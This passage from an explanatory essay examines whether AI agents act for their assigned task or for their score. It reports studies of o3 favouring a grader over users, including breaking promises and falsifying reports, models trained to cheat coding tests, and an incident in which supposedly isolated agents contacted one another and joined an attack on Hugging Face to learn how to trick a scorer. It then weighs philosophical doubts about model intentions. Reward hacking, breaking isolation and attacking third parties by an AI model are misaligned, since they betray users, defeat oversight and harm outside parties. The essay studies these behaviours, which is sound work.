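In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late model therefore mostly kept its promise when leadership wanted the task finished, and mostly broke it when leadership wanted honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. On harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model also sided more with the grader at later stages, while its choices between other parties changed little.

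Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known aims. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether they had trained a model to please the user, the grader or the developer. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader, perhaps because the training hadn't worked well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models trained to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

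This is strong evidence that a model can do an assigned task for the sake of its score, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. OpenAI also didn't release the stages that the researchers tested. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two unreleased stages, and a discussion of the result tentatively attributes this to safety training. That training may have changed the model's aims or only hidden them. An auditor also couldn't use the method on one disputed payment, because it reveals a tendency in the model, not what the model was responding to in that case.

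Something similar happened outside a controlled experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI gave agents a series of cybersecurity tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated made contact with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tasks OpenAI assigned led to the attack, but the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

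### What the agent writes about its reasons

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the investigators looked for evidence of motive in the reasoning that the agents wrote down before acting. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it. Models sometimes state such aims openly. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray note mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should please the grader, and answers 4.

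Written reasoning that doesn't mention the grader is harder to interpret. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late stages of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs, but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of runs, therefore, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

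Even an open statement may not explain the action that follows. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that models wrote more about grading and oversight as o3's training went on. But Højmark and colleagues note that such reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to the final action. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* also questions how Schoen and Nitishinskaya read their transcripts.

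Asking an agent afterwards what goal it was following works reasonably well on average. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift describes agents that had spent time on a different goal before they could return to the one they were given. When the researchers asked them this question, the share that named a changed goal rose and fell with the changes in their behaviour. When no other messages pressured the agents, however, those that named a changed goal almost always described a mixture of the old and new ones. If an invoice agent answers "I paid the plumber and earned the fee", the auditor still can't tell which of the two it was aiming at.

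A written admission of a rival aim is therefore worth investigating, especially if the agent's actions fit it. A statement that the agent paid for the user's sake is much weaker evidence, since an agent that only wanted to earn the fee or satisfy the grader could write the same sentence. People's accounts of their own motives can be unreliable too, since someone like Davidson's poisoner may be sincere and still be wrong about why he acted.

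### If language models have no intentions

All of this assumes that a language model can aim at something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems have the intentions or forms of agency that people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words can be about things in the world because the model produces them using a reliable mapping between its internal states and those things. The overview objects that this wouldn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally.

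*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models can't have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Mandelkern and Linzen had suggested that a speaker might need only "lightweight" intentions, and saw no clear argument that models couldn't have them. The paper replies that lightweight intentions may settle which language someone is speaking, but that resolving an ambiguity often takes a specific intention to refer to one thing rather than another. For example, "I have paid the plumber" would be ambiguous if the inbox held invoices from two plumbers.

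Others are more willing to credit models with something like a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticizes arguments meant to debunk this idea. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues treat beliefs as internal representations that form in response to a prompt, and report signs that these guide a model's actions.

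If the sceptics are right, the invoice agent never intends to pay anyone, so philosophers can't ask whether its intention caused the payment in the right way. But there is still a fact about whether it would have paid if the user had already settled the bill, and that fact matters to the user. The o3 results also still hold, because they are about how behaviour changes with training, whether or not the model wants anything. We could replace "the agent was aiming at the fee" with "the fee controlled what the agent did" and an auditor would lose little useful information.

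The loss would be greater for two agents that would behave identically in every situation the auditor can arrange. If intentions are real states of a model, there may be a fact about which aim each was acting on. If they aren't, the agents can still differ in how they arrive at the payment. Arghal and colleagues looked for such differences by training small programs, called probes, to read a model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the moves the agent was planning. The agent's actions broadly fitted what they found.

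A probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it. Showing that requires changing the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes too. According to Højmark and colleagues, when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour shifted and it earned less reward in training. If someone could find an equally clear representation of the fee in the invoice agent, they could suppress it at the moment of payment and see whether the agent still paid the plumber.
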